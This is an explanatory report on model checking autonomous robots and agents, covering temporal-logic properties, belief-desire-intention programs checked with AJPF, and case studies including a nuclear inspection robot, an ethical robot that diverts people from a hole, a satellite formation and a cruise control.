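# Model checking agents that act in the physical world: how the environment and the planner are modelled

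## What it means to model check an agent that acts

Model checking is an automatic method for finding out whether a system can ever break a stated requirement. An engineer supplies a finite model of the system and a precise version of the requirement, and a program called the model checker explores everything the model can do, looking for a violation. The field dates from 1981, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently wrote its founding papers. Their Turing Lecture, *Model Checking*, describes how the field began.

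Much of the early work on model checking dealt with communication protocols and computer hardware, but some of it dealt with machines that act in the physical world. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) reports that model checking exposed five unknown errors in one module of the controller of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in 1998. Testing missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found, and it caused a deadlock (programs waiting for each other forever) during a flight experiment, 96 million km from Earth. A test follows only one path through the software, so testing can find errors but cannot show that none remain. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation are not enough for robots that make their own decisions, often where a failure could hurt someone.

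Most of what matters when checking a robot is not software. A model checker can return a program to an earlier state and try another branch, but it cannot do this with a corridor or a person walking down it. Every check of a physical agent therefore combines some software, or a model of it, with a finite model of the relevant parts of the physical world.

### States, runs and properties

A state assigns a value to everything the model records at one moment. Suppose a model of an inspection robot records only whether there is an obstacle ahead and whether the robot is moving. The model then has four states. A transition is a step from one state to the next, usually labelled with an action such as "stop". Baier and Katoen call the whole structure a transition system and define it as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L). Its components are, in order, the states, the actions, the transitions, the initial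 states, a set of simple facts such as "obstacle ahead", and a function that lists which of those facts hold in each state.

A run starts in an initial state and follows transitions, possibly forever. Even the four-state robot can have infinitely many runs. The checker covers them by searching the finite graph of states instead of listing each run.

Some states have several outgoing transitions. The choice between them is nondeterministic, which means that the model allows each one without giving its likelihood, and the checker tries them all. Tripakis (2019), in the lecture slides *Transition systems*, points out that this is convenient because a modeller can leave things out. For example, if an obstacle may or may not appear at each step, the model need not include whatever puts it there.

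A property is a precise statement about runs. Engineers usually write properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". This report uses two of the time operators.

- □p, "always p", holds if p is true at every moment of the run. □¬collision means that the robot never collides with anything.
- ◇p, "eventually p", holds if p is true at some moment of the run. ◇at_charger means that the robot reaches its charger sooner or later.

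The operators can be combined, as in □(too_close → ◇stopped), which means that whenever the robot is too close to something, it is stopped at that moment or a later one. The operator ◇ sets no deadline, so a robot that stops an hour later satisfies the formula.

A model satisfies a property only if every run does, and a run that breaks it is a counterexample. A counterexample to □¬collision (the robot never collides) is a finite stretch of a run that ends in a collision. No finite stretch can disprove ◇at_charger (the robot eventually reaches the charger), because the robot might still arrive, so the checker looks for a loop of states that the robot can repeat forever without reaching the charger. The engineer replays the run to find the cause. The design may be wrong, but Baier and Katoen warn that the fault may equally lie in the model, or in a formula that does not express what the engineer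 meant.

### The loop between agent and world

A robot works in a closed loop. Its sensors measure the world, and software turns the measurements into percepts, which are yes-or-no facts such as "obstacle ahead". A planner then picks an action, and a control system turns the action into motor signals. The robot's movement changes the world, which alters the next measurement. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose testing the hardware in real environments, studying the continuous control through mathematical analysis and simulation, and using formal verification only for the agent that makes the high-level choices.

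*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a safety agent to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. A laser scanner measures distances, and Java code passes the agent the percept "too_close" if the nearest reading is under 5 cm. The agent's only rule is to send the stop command and record the belief "stopped" when it receives "too_close". Another program then replaces every speed command from the robot's navigation software with zero.

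| Part of the loop | In the inspection robot | During model checking |
|---|---|---|
| World | Walls, barrels, storage drums | Stand-in |
| Sensors and their processing | Laser scanner, comparison with 5 cm | Stand-in that hands over percepts directly |
| Safety agent | One rule: if too close, stop | The checker executes the program itself |
| Route planner | Standard navigation software | Left out |
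| Control system and motors | Override program, wheels | Stand-in |

Benjumea and colleagues verified the logic of the override program separately, with a proof tool. They did not verify the route planner, because the purpose of the safety agent is to catch the planner's mistakes.

The checker can execute the safety agent because the agent is a short program in a language built for checking. Planners that search for plans or are neural networks often need stand-ins of their own. Checking depends just as much on the agent's percepts. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper with nearly the same title as the 2013 article, Dennis observes that such an agent rarely decides on exact sensor values. Other components signal whether a value has crossed a threshold, so the agent decides on a handful of yes-or-no facts, which have only finitely many combinations.

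### Two rules and four cases

Dennis's smallest example has two rules: the agent stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows the path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Two percepts give four cases, and the outcome depends on which rule has priority.

| Percepts | Stop rule has priority | Follow rule has priority |
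|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | No command | No command |
| Obstacle, no path | Stop | Stop |
| No obstacle, path | Follow | Follow |
| Obstacle and path | Stop | Follow: the property fails |

Each rule is correct on its own. With the priorities reversed, the agent still behaves properly in three of the four cases, so a tester who tries the obstacle and the path separately will find nothing wrong. The checker finds the fault because it checks all four. Its counterexample is the run in which both percepts hold and the agent drives on.

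Dennis reports that the method typically finds errors of this kind, where the programmer has not settled what should happen when several events coincide. Fisher and colleagues found one in a satellite program. A broken fuel line could push the satellite off its path, and the agent had rules for repairing the fault and returning. If a message ordering the satellite to a different position arrived during the recovery, the agent could try to go to two places at once. They discovered the bug when they tried and failed to verify that the agent would always get back onto its path.

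A person can check four cases by hand, but each additional percept doubles the number of cases, and percepts can change again after every action. The resulting exponential growth is called state explosion.

### Programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions

Dennis's two rules are a small example of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) separates three senses of the term: a philosophical account of humans as planning agents, due to Michael Bratman; a logic, due mainly to Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff; and a style of programming that borrows from both. Only the programming style matters much here. In such a program, a belief is an entry in a stored list of facts, and it may be false. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. The programmer writes plans, each with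 a trigger, a condition on beliefs and a series of steps. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes it has money but no food, takes on the goal of going to the shop, buys food, takes on the goal of going home, eats, and records that it has eaten.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a checker for programs of this kind, including those written in Gwendolen, the language of the inspection robot's safety agent. It extends Java PathFinder, a checker for Java programs built around a modified Java virtual machine, the software layer that executes Java code. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), the virtual machine follows one path to its end, goes back to the last point where another option was available, and takes that option. It skips states it has already explored. Where the Java code makes a random choice, AJPF follows both branches. If a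 run breaks the property, AJPF returns that run as the counterexample.

The formulas that AJPF checks combine □ and ◇ with operators that describe the agent's internal state and actions. **B** stands for what the agent believes, **G** for its goals, **I** for its intentions and **A** for the action it has just taken. Another operator, **P**, refers to percepts that hold in the environment, so a formula can distinguish these from the agent's beliefs.

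Fisher and colleagues prefer to check an agent's beliefs and choices rather than outcomes. For a search-and-rescue robot, they verified □(**B** can_leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty)), which means that whenever the robot believes it can leave the area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that nobody is there. If the sensors missed someone under the rubble, the agent has in their view still decided correctly, just as we judge a competent person by the information they had. They also argue that no model of the world could be exact enough to guarantee outcomes. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but Fisher and colleagues accept that somebody must analyse the accuracy of the beliefs separately, since a robot that reasons perfectly from bad sensor data can still abandon survivors.

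### Checking the program or a separate model of it

AJPF does program model checking, which means it runs the agent's own code. The older approach is to write or generate a model of the program in the checker's input language and check that model. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes an early example for BDI agents, in which researchers translated programs written in a restricted version of AgentSpeak into Promela, the input language of the checker SPIN.

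A translation can be wrong, and a proof about a faulty translation shows little about the original program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) therefore identifies the benefit of AJPF as checking the code the agent will run in operation. However, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes program model checking as typically much slower than the standard kind. In one of Dennis's examples, a simple cruise-control agent, AJPF needed over 32 minutes for 4,906 states. AJPF can also only explore Java, which is a serious restriction for robots because someone has to write a Java program to supply the agent's percepts during the check.

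### What "exhaustive" means

Writers on model checking often call it exhaustive, meaning that the checker covers all runs of the model, not everything that could happen to the machine. Running the agent's real code does not change this, because the environment that supplies its percepts is still a model. The checker also examines only the properties somebody has written down.

The inspection robot was originally required to stop immediately when an obstacle was within 5 cm. Benjumea and colleagues verified □(**B** too_close → ◇**B** stopped), meaning that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The property has no deadline because AJPF cannot express one. The agent's rule itself adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the command, so the proof would still succeed if the wheels ignored the command. The listing of the stand-in environment in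 *Safe-ROS*, a fragment of the full code, switches the percept "stopped" on and off at random but has no line that produces "too_close". If the environment contained only those lines, the agent would never believe it was too close, and the property would hold only because its condition was never met. The better evidence about the physical robot comes from the laboratory, where Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into its path and it stopped every time.

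A result about the model can carry over to the machine if the model includes every behaviour of the machine. An over-approximation is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If no run of the over-approximation contains a collision, no run of the original does either. Dennis and colleagues build their environments this way. They work out which percepts the agent can receive and let the checker try every combination, whether or not the real world could produce it. The argument holds only if the list of percepts is complete and the real components pass them on correctly. Over-approximation does not help with a hazard for which the agent has no percept.

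The extra behaviour causes false alarms. Suppose the property is ◇at_charger and the environment may report an obstacle at any step. In one run it reports an obstacle at every step forever, so the robot never moves and the property fails. If obstacles in the real building always clear after a while, this run is a spurious counterexample, meaning that it is possible in the model but not in the real system. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents an automatic method that analyses each spurious counterexample and refines the model to exclude it. Simplifying the planner can also cause false alarms. Dennis and colleagues note that engineers who concentrate on the physics often replace the decision-making with a nondeterministic choice among all its possible results, and then get alarms about actions that the real decision-maker would have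 vetoed.

Nondeterministic choice does not distinguish a sensor that fails once a year from one that fails every minute. When the rates matter and estimates are available, a modeller can use a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every next state, or a Markov decision process, in which those probabilities also depend on the action the agent picks. Probabilistic model checking tools such as PRISM and Storm can then compute, for example, the probability that a robot eventually completes its mission. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys the field.

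## A worked case of a robot that keeps people away from a hole

One small experiment has been both run with physical robots and model checked with AJPF, so we can see what the modelling changed. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot that leaves its route to stop someone from walking into a hole (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). Dennis, Fisher and Winfield then rebuilt the whole experiment in Java and tested what they could prove about it (*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, 2015).

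### The experiment

Winfield, Blum and Liu used e-pucks, small and fairly simple mobile robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. One robot, A, had to reach a target without entering the square. Another robot, H, stood in for a person. H drove straight ahead and swerved around anything its infrared sensors picked up, but it could not detect the hole. A could therefore protect H by driving into its path, which would make H swerve.

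A component called the consequence engine decided when A should do this. Every half second, it took both robots' positions from a tracking system and simulated the next ten seconds for each action open to A. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could cover about 300 seconds of movement, enough for 30 actions. Each action was a drive to one of 30 points in the area around the hole and the target. The engine assumed that H would keep its speed and heading. This was not quite true, but the engine restarted from new positions every half second, and the error shrank as A came closer to H.

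Winfield and colleagues use a simplified example to explain how the robot chooses an action. The engine gives each predicted outcome a danger score, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the human | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
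| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the human, which here is "ahead right". The program on the real robots instead combined several considerations, including the distance to the target and the danger to each robot, into one weighted sum per action and chose the action with the best sum.

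On its own, A avoided the hole every time. With one "human" in the arena, A diverted it in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human", H2, with both "humans" heading for the hole from the same distance. A saved at least one "human" in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%), including 3 runs (9%) in which it saved both. In the other 14 runs, both ended up in the hole.

In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) attributes many of the failures to dithering. The engine could reverse its choice every half second, so A sometimes wavered between the two robots until it could reach neither. Noise contributed a lot to the successes. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine often detected danger to one slightly before the other, and A went to that one. Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule but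 left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

### From the arena to a grid

AJPF could not check this set-up as it stood. Positions in the arena vary continuously, so the number of possible states is infinite, and a search that must visit every state would never finish. AJPF also explores only Java, so anything that influences a run has to be written in Java. The engine was a Python program, its simulator was separate software, and H was hardware. Dennis and colleagues wrote Java replacements for all three in less than a week.

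The world is a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side, and the hole lies between the robot and its target. At each time step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. A collision with the robot holds the human back.

The engine gets its predictions from a short geometric rule instead of the simulator. For each possible move, the Java code draws a straight line from the robot's square to the destination and lists every square the line touches.

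- If the hole is on the list, the prediction is that the robot falls in.
- If a human is on the list, the prediction is a collision, which counts against both the robot and the human.
- If a human is standing next to the hole, the prediction is that the human falls in.

The rule about humans next to the hole is pessimistic, since such a human has only an even chance of taking the fatal step. It is also short-sighted because a human two squares away counts as safe, so the robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until that person has moved at least once.

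| In the arena | In the model |
|---|---|
| Continuous positions | 25 squares |
| A covers at most 1 m in the ten seconds it looks ahead | The robot reaches any square in one step |
| "Humans" drive steadily and swerve around obstacles | Humans step toward the hole with a 50% chance |
| Simulator looks ten seconds ahead | Line-crossing rule looks one move ahead |
| Weighted sum of several considerations | Scores compared in order of priority, humans first |
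| Starting positions and times vary slightly | Every run starts from the same state |

### How the modelled engine chooses

The engine in the model has no weighted sum. It filters the available actions once for each type of actor, in order of priority. Let A be the set of actions still available, out(a, h) the outcomes predicted for actors of type h if the robot takes action a, and f the score of an outcome. The filter for type h is

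keep(h, A) = { a ∈ A : Σ f(o) over out(a, h) ≤ Σ f(o) over out(a′, h), for every a′ ∈ A }

The function keep(h, A) returns the actions in A whose total score for h is lowest, including ties. Humans come before the robot, so the engine computes keep(robot, keep(human, A)). The robot then picks the remaining action that ends closest to its target.

In the table of four actions, the human's totals are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Only "ahead right" passes the filter for humans, so the filter for the robot doesn't change the result. When no action harms a human, every action passes the first filter, and the filter for the robot then removes any move that crosses the hole.

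Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe the change from a weighted sum to a priority order as part of making the system checkable. With arbitrary numerical values, the checker can face an infinite or at least very large number of states. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights, including those used on the e-pucks, give the same behaviour as a priority order. However, a strict order cannot express some sensible trade-offs, such as letting a robot pass slightly too close to a person to escape its own destruction.

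Adding up the scores matters when there are two humans. *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), the Verifiable Autonomy project's open laboratory notebook, records that an early version of the engine used only the worst score among the humans. Suppose the robot can save only one of them, by colliding with that person. Under the early rule, saving one and saving nobody both score 10, so the engine has no preference. With sums, saving one scores 14 and saving nobody scores 20, so the robot saves the one it can. After Dennis changed the rule, the computed probability that human 1 falls dropped from 0.125 to 0, and the probability that both fall from 0.0625 to 0.

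### What held on the grid and what failed

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in some runs one of them does.

The robot cannot go straight to the target, so its first move is to the far corner, which is as close to the target as it can safely get in one move. If human 2 steps up to the edge of the hole in the meantime, the hole can end up directly between the robot and human 2. Because the robot can only travel in a straight line, it then needs two moves to go around the hole, and by that time human 2 may have fallen.

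Dennis and colleagues then looked for a weaker property that would tell them whether the robot helps when it can. They added two percepts for each human, one for being in danger and one for the existence of a safe path from the robot to that human. These percepts do not affect the robot's behaviour and exist only so that a formula can refer to them. For human 1, the property is

□((**B** danger(h1) ∧ **B** path_to(h1)) → □¬**B** fallen(h1))

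It means that if the robot ever believes human 1 is in danger and within reach, it will never afterwards believe that human 1 has fallen. (In the paper's printed formula, the first □ covers only the condition, but the explanation in words applies "always" to the whole implication.) AJPF proved this property and the matching one for human 2.

It is slightly surprising that both properties hold, because if the two humans reached the edge at the same moment and the robot had a clear path to each, it would have to abandon one of them and one property would fail. Dennis and colleagues explain that this never happens in the model. Whenever both humans move at once, the robot is already in the far corner with the hole between it and human 2, so it has no safe path to human 2 and the property holds trivially. They call this an artefact of the set-up and say that a random choice among equally good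 opening moves would have changed the outcome. The model therefore omits the dilemma that made the real robot fail in 14 of 33 runs, and the proofs don't show how the engine would handle it.

### The probability that someone falls

The failed proof shows only that a fall is possible. To find out how likely a fall is, Dennis and colleagues exported the model from AJPF to the probabilistic checker PRISM. The exported model is a Markov chain with 58 states, according to the notebook. PRISM calculated that the robot reaches its target with probability 1 and that human 1 never falls.

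The paper gives human 2's probability of falling as 0.71875, but the notebook suggests that this is the probability of *never* falling. Its log shows 0.71875 as the result of the query P=? [G !human2_in_hole] (variable name simplified), where G is PRISM's notation for □. The probability of falling would then be 1 − 0.71875 = 0.28125. The log's result for human 1 matches the paper's, so the paper very probably reports this same computation with the human 2 result mislabelled.

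On either reading, the model's results are far from the experiment's. Human 1 never falls in the model, so at least one human is safe in every run, compared with 58% of runs in the arena. Both humans are safe in about 72% of the model's runs if the log is right, or 28% if the paper is right, compared with 9% in the arena.

Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the crude environment, in which the robot can reach any point in one step. A real e-puck needs time to get from one "human" to the other. This simplification also removes the dithering, since a robot that completes every move in one step cannot get caught halfway when the engine changes its choice. In the arena, both humans drove steadily toward the hole, and small differences in their starts decided the result. On the grid, a human may stand still and stay safe without help, so a human who did not fall was not necessarily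 saved by the robot. The 50% chance is a modelling choice, not a measurement of the e-pucks' behaviour. PRISM's result is exact for the grid, but it does not estimate how often the physical robot would succeed.

### Checking the engine without a world

The results on the grid depend on one starting position and on details such as the robot's opening move. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to know whether the engine applies its priorities correctly in any world, so they replaced the grid with an environment that offers the engine four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, which do not stand for particular movements.

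When the engine requests predictions, this environment randomly assigns each action any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, and the robot collides with something. Each action therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes, and the four actions together have 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. AJPF explores all of them, including some that could never occur on the grid, where the robot always collides when the human does.

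The engine originally had no beliefs for a formula to refer to. Dennis and colleagues extended it to store its predictions and its selected actions as beliefs, and then proved

□((**B** selected(a₁) ∧ **B** outcome(a₁, human_falls)) → (**B** outcome(a₂, human_falls) ∧ **B** outcome(a₃, human_falls) ∧ **B** outcome(a₄, human_falls)))

This property means that the engine selects an action that it predicts will send the human into the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. With the scores used earlier, an action scores at most 4 for harm to the human if the human does not fall and at least 10 if the human does, so one alternative without a predicted fall is enough to eliminate a₁. The engine still selects a₁ despite a predicted human fall in 1,296 of the 65,536 combinations, so the property does not hold merely because its condition never arises.

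They proved a similar property for the robot. The engine selects an action that drops the robot into the hole only if every alternative would also drop it into the hole, make the human fall, or make the human collide with something. According to the notebook, AJPF took almost two hours to check one property of the isolated engine.

### What each check establishes

The isolated check supports the claim that, in any world with four actions and these kinds of outcome, the engine respects the intended order of harms as long as its predictions are right. The grid offers more than four moves, and the e-puck had about 30. The result very likely extends to these larger sets of actions because the filter compares actions in pairs, but that argument was made by hand and not checked with AJPF.

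The isolated check also misses two problems that the grid exposes. The early scoring rule gave the robot no reason to save one person if it could not save both, yet it would have passed the ordering property for human falls, because each outcome appears at most once per action and the engine never has to compare one human falling with two. The robot's opening move also leaves it on the wrong side of the hole, which a check without geometry cannot detect. However, the grid's results on the humans' safety hold only for that grid and that starting position.

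The real engine depends on a simulator that estimates where a robot and a person will be over the next ten seconds. Both checks replace that simulator with something much simpler, so neither tests its predictions. The evidence that those predictions were good enough comes from the arena.

Another gap is that AJPF checked the Java rewrite rather than the Python original that ran on the e-pucks. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this gap in a later system for NAO robots, which are small humanoids, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote the decision-making part in Python as BDI rules and built a translator that turns those rules into Java structures for AJPF. The rules compare two options at a time, for example by whether one keeps the human further from danger than the other. The checker can then try every combination of comparison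 results without handling the distances. The check does not cover the simulator or the rest of the Python code, and the translator accepts only a restricted form of Python. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend building a model checker that works directly on Python.

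## Modelling the environment as whatever the agent might perceive

The isolated check of the consequence engine left out the arena and let the engine's predictions take every combination of values. The same idea works for an agent and its sensors, because the world can influence an agent's decisions only through what the agent perceives. A checker that tries every possible percept therefore does not need a model of walls, people or orbits. Dennis and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2013 and applied it to a rescue robot, a satellite and a car's cruise control. The method has four main steps.

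1. The engineer lists the agent's inputs by reading the code that feeds the agent and noting every percept and message it can deliver.
2. The engineer replaces that code with a small Java environment. Whenever the agent acts, the environment picks a random set of inputs. AJPF explores all the sets.
3. AJPF checks properties of the agent's beliefs, goals and actions in this environment.
4. The engineer states assumptions about the world as separate logical formulas and derives stronger conclusions from them.

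The engineer has to start again from the first step if the agent's program changes, but repeating the fourth step is enough if the engineer has only learned more about the world.

Dennis calls such an environment unstructured because it assumes nothing about which percepts occur together or follow one another. A structured environment rules out some of these combinations or sequences. Even an unstructured environment makes one assumption, which is that new percepts arrive only when the agent acts. This is because Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous to keep the search small. If a real thruster breaks while the agent is still reasoning, no run of the model matches what happened, so in that respect the model is not an over-approximation.

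The method also needs a decision-maker separate from the control software. Michael Fisher said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that such layered designs appear increasingly common, but that it is hard to get definitive evidence of how autonomous systems are built internally (*Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, 2014).

### Beliefs in place of facts

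This approach models what the agent might perceive but not the world itself, so it cannot be used to verify properties of the world. Dennis and colleagues therefore replace □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with □**B**¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". They likewise replace ◇good with ◇**B** good, meaning that the agent eventually believes that something good has happened.

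Read literally, □**B**¬bad requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. This is slightly stronger than requiring that the agent never believe something bad is happening, because an agent with no belief either way meets only the weaker requirement. AJPF accepts only a simple fact after **B**, so an engineer can check only the weaker version, □¬**B** bad.

As with the search-and-rescue robot, one objection is that the agent's beliefs can be false. Dennis and colleagues give the same answer as before, that their guarantees cover the agent's decisions and that the sensors and control system need a separate analysis. They also argue that a single model of everything would hide its assumptions about the physical world in its code, where the people relying on the result might never see them. They add that the agent often replaces a human pilot or driver and works with a control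 system that engineers already trust, so the remaining question is whether the agent decides as a person would, given the same information.

Their cruise control shows how the two analyses are meant to fit together. Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor had already used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars following certain rules never collide. The rules depend on a safe distance. Suppose the car behind accelerates as hard as it can for one full reaction time and then brakes at its weakest rate, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The distance is safe if the car behind still stops short. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that receives the percept "safe" when this condition holds, and proved

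□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

which means that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. They assumed that the percept is calculated correctly.

This formula covers only part of what the collision proof needs. Under the rules of Loos and colleagues, a moving car that is not at a safe distance must brake. An agent that held its speed instead would break those rules but still satisfy the formula. The agent does have a plan for braking, but the formula does not test it. A later cruise control experiment, described below, checks a braking property, but that property has no deadline, whereas the collision proof relies on a fixed maximum reaction time.

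### A search robot on nine squares

The simplest of the three cases is a robot that searches a 3 by 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. Its only percept is whether it sees a human in its current square, and the environment answers yes or no at random. An earlier section quoted one property of this robot, about when it may leave. Dennis and colleagues also proved

□¬**B** human → (◇**B** at(0,0) ∧ ◇**B** at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇**B** at(2,2))

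which means that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in each of the nine squares.

So far nothing guarantees that the robot finds anyone. For that, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it really is.
- The human never moves.

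The conclusion follows by contradiction. Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human. By the property AJPF proved, it eventually believes it is in the human's square. By the second assumption this belief is true, so by the first assumption the robot believes it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. The robot must therefore believe at some point that it sees the human, and by the first assumption that belief is true. Dennis and colleagues confirmed this argument with a separate automatic prover. The proof fails without the third assumption, because a person who walks around might always be in a different square from the robot.

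The proof relies on the second assumption more than it first appears. In the printed program, the robot adds the belief that it is in the new square just before it sends the command to drive there, so, as with the inspection robot, the proof does not depend on whether the robot actually moves. Everything physical is left to the assumptions, which are at least explicit.

A second robot lifts rubble off the person until a percept reports that the area is clear. In a random environment that percept may never arrive, so nobody can prove that the robot will ever believe the person is free. Dennis and colleagues instead proved that if the robot believes there is a person at some position, it eventually either intends to free that person or believes the person is free. To prove that the intention leads to the belief that the person is free, they assumed that a robot with this intention will eventually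 believe the rubble has been cleared.

### A satellite that nobody designed for checking

Dennis and colleagues wrote the rescue robot example to illustrate the method. The satellite software came from another project, whose programmers had not planned to verify it. It had to move a satellite into position in a formation in low Earth orbit and switch to a second fuel line if the first ruptured.

The satellite's control software works with continuous quantities such as fuel pressure. A separate program, the abstraction engine, turns these into yes-or-no facts for the agent. For example, it adds the fact broken(x) when the output pressure of thruster x drops below 1, and removes it when the pressure rises above 1 again. All information from the sensors passes through this program, so the engineers could list the agent's percepts by finding every line that adds or removes such a fact. They found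 four kinds:

- the satellite is close to a given position
- a given thruster is broken
- a given thruster is using a given fuel line
- a plan for reaching a given position has arrived.

The control software generates a new name for each plan, which could have made the list endless. The agent passes the name on without examining it, so a single placeholder could stand for all the names.

A completely random environment is too hostile for this satellite. It may never deliver a plan, and then the satellite never reaches its position. Dennis and colleagues dealt with this by writing assumptions into the formula:

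(PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds) → ◇**B** maintaining(middle)

PlanningSucceeds means that whenever the agent asks for a plan, it eventually believes it has one. PlanExecutionSucceeds means that whenever it carries out a plan, it eventually believes it is in position. The whole formula means that if both hold, the agent eventually believes it is keeping its place in the middle of the line. A run that violates either assumption satisfies the formula automatically, so it no longer counts as a counterexample.

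| Thrusters that may break | Percepts that vary | Possible sets of percepts | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| x | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| x, y and z | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The rows cover different properties. With three breakable thrusters, Dennis and colleagues proved only that, if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is keeping its position or that a thruster is broken. With thruster x alone, they proved that the agent eventually believes it is in position, given two further assumptions: changing the fuel line eventually makes the agent believe the thruster is no longer broken, and a broken thruster never forces it to abort. They could not extend this result to all three thrusters because AJPF converts a formula into an automaton that it runs alongside the program, and the extra assumptions made the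 automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

The assumption about changing the fuel line requires only that the agent come to believe, even briefly, that the thruster works. After switching lines, the abstraction engine waits and then withdraws broken(x) without checking the pressure. If the second line has ruptured too, broken(x) returns with the next reading, but the agent may have believed in the meantime that the thruster worked. The assumption about aborting, not this one, rules out a double failure.

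The team had tested the software thoroughly before model checking it. In simulation, a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and in the laboratory people pushed model satellites off course by hand. Model checking still found cases that testing had missed, in which information changed unusually fast. For example, a thruster could break after the satellite had aborted, or a repaired thruster could report a fault again. The team added plans to handle both cases.

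They also checked a leader agent that assigns four satellites to their places. It has no sensors and receives only messages, so the engineers worked out its possible inputs from the code of the other satellites. They verified that if every satellite that receives an assignment eventually reports that it is in place, the leader eventually believes that the line is complete. This check took 1,381 states and 18 minutes, while checking a change from a square to a line took 3,333 states and over an hour. The modelled environment sends only messages that the known satellites can send, so the results do not cover corrupted messages or an unknown sender.

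### Cruise control with and without assumptions

The satellite's assumptions are in the formula, where readers of the theorem can see them, but they make the formula harder to check. An engineer can instead build assumptions into the environment, so that it never produces the percepts they rule out. This makes checking easier, but the assumptions are easier to overlook.

The cruise control agent has four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. An unstructured environment can therefore supply 2⁴ = 16 sets of percepts each time the car acts. Four of these have the driver pressing both pedals, and excluding them leaves 12. Dennis describes an experiment that also assumed the driver accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10. The property was

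□(**B** safe → □◇(**B** safe ∨ **B** braking))

The formula means that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always come back to believing either that it is safe or that it is braking. The first **B** safe is necessary because the agent brakes when it loses the belief "safe", and it can lose that belief only after holding it.

Without assumptions, AJPF took 32 minutes and 17 seconds for 4,906 states, or 0.39 seconds per state. With both assumptions, it took 8 minutes and 22 seconds for 1,677 states, or 0.30 seconds per state. The assumptions reduced the number of states to about a third and the time to about a quarter.

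Two other publications report versions of this experiment. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) is a short paper, and *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account.

| Version | Without assumptions | With assumptions | States remaining | Seconds per state, without and with |
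|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues, 2018 | 949 states, 18:55 min | 355 states, 4:45 min | 37% | 1.20, 0.80 |
| Dennis | 4,906 states, 32:17 min | 1,677 states, 8:22 min | 34% | 0.39, 0.30 |
| Ferrando and colleagues, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12:07 min | 2,947 states, 4:33 min | 40% | 0.10, 0.09 |

The absolute figures vary a lot, presumably because the programs and computers changed, but the assumptions removed about 60 to 66% of the states each time.

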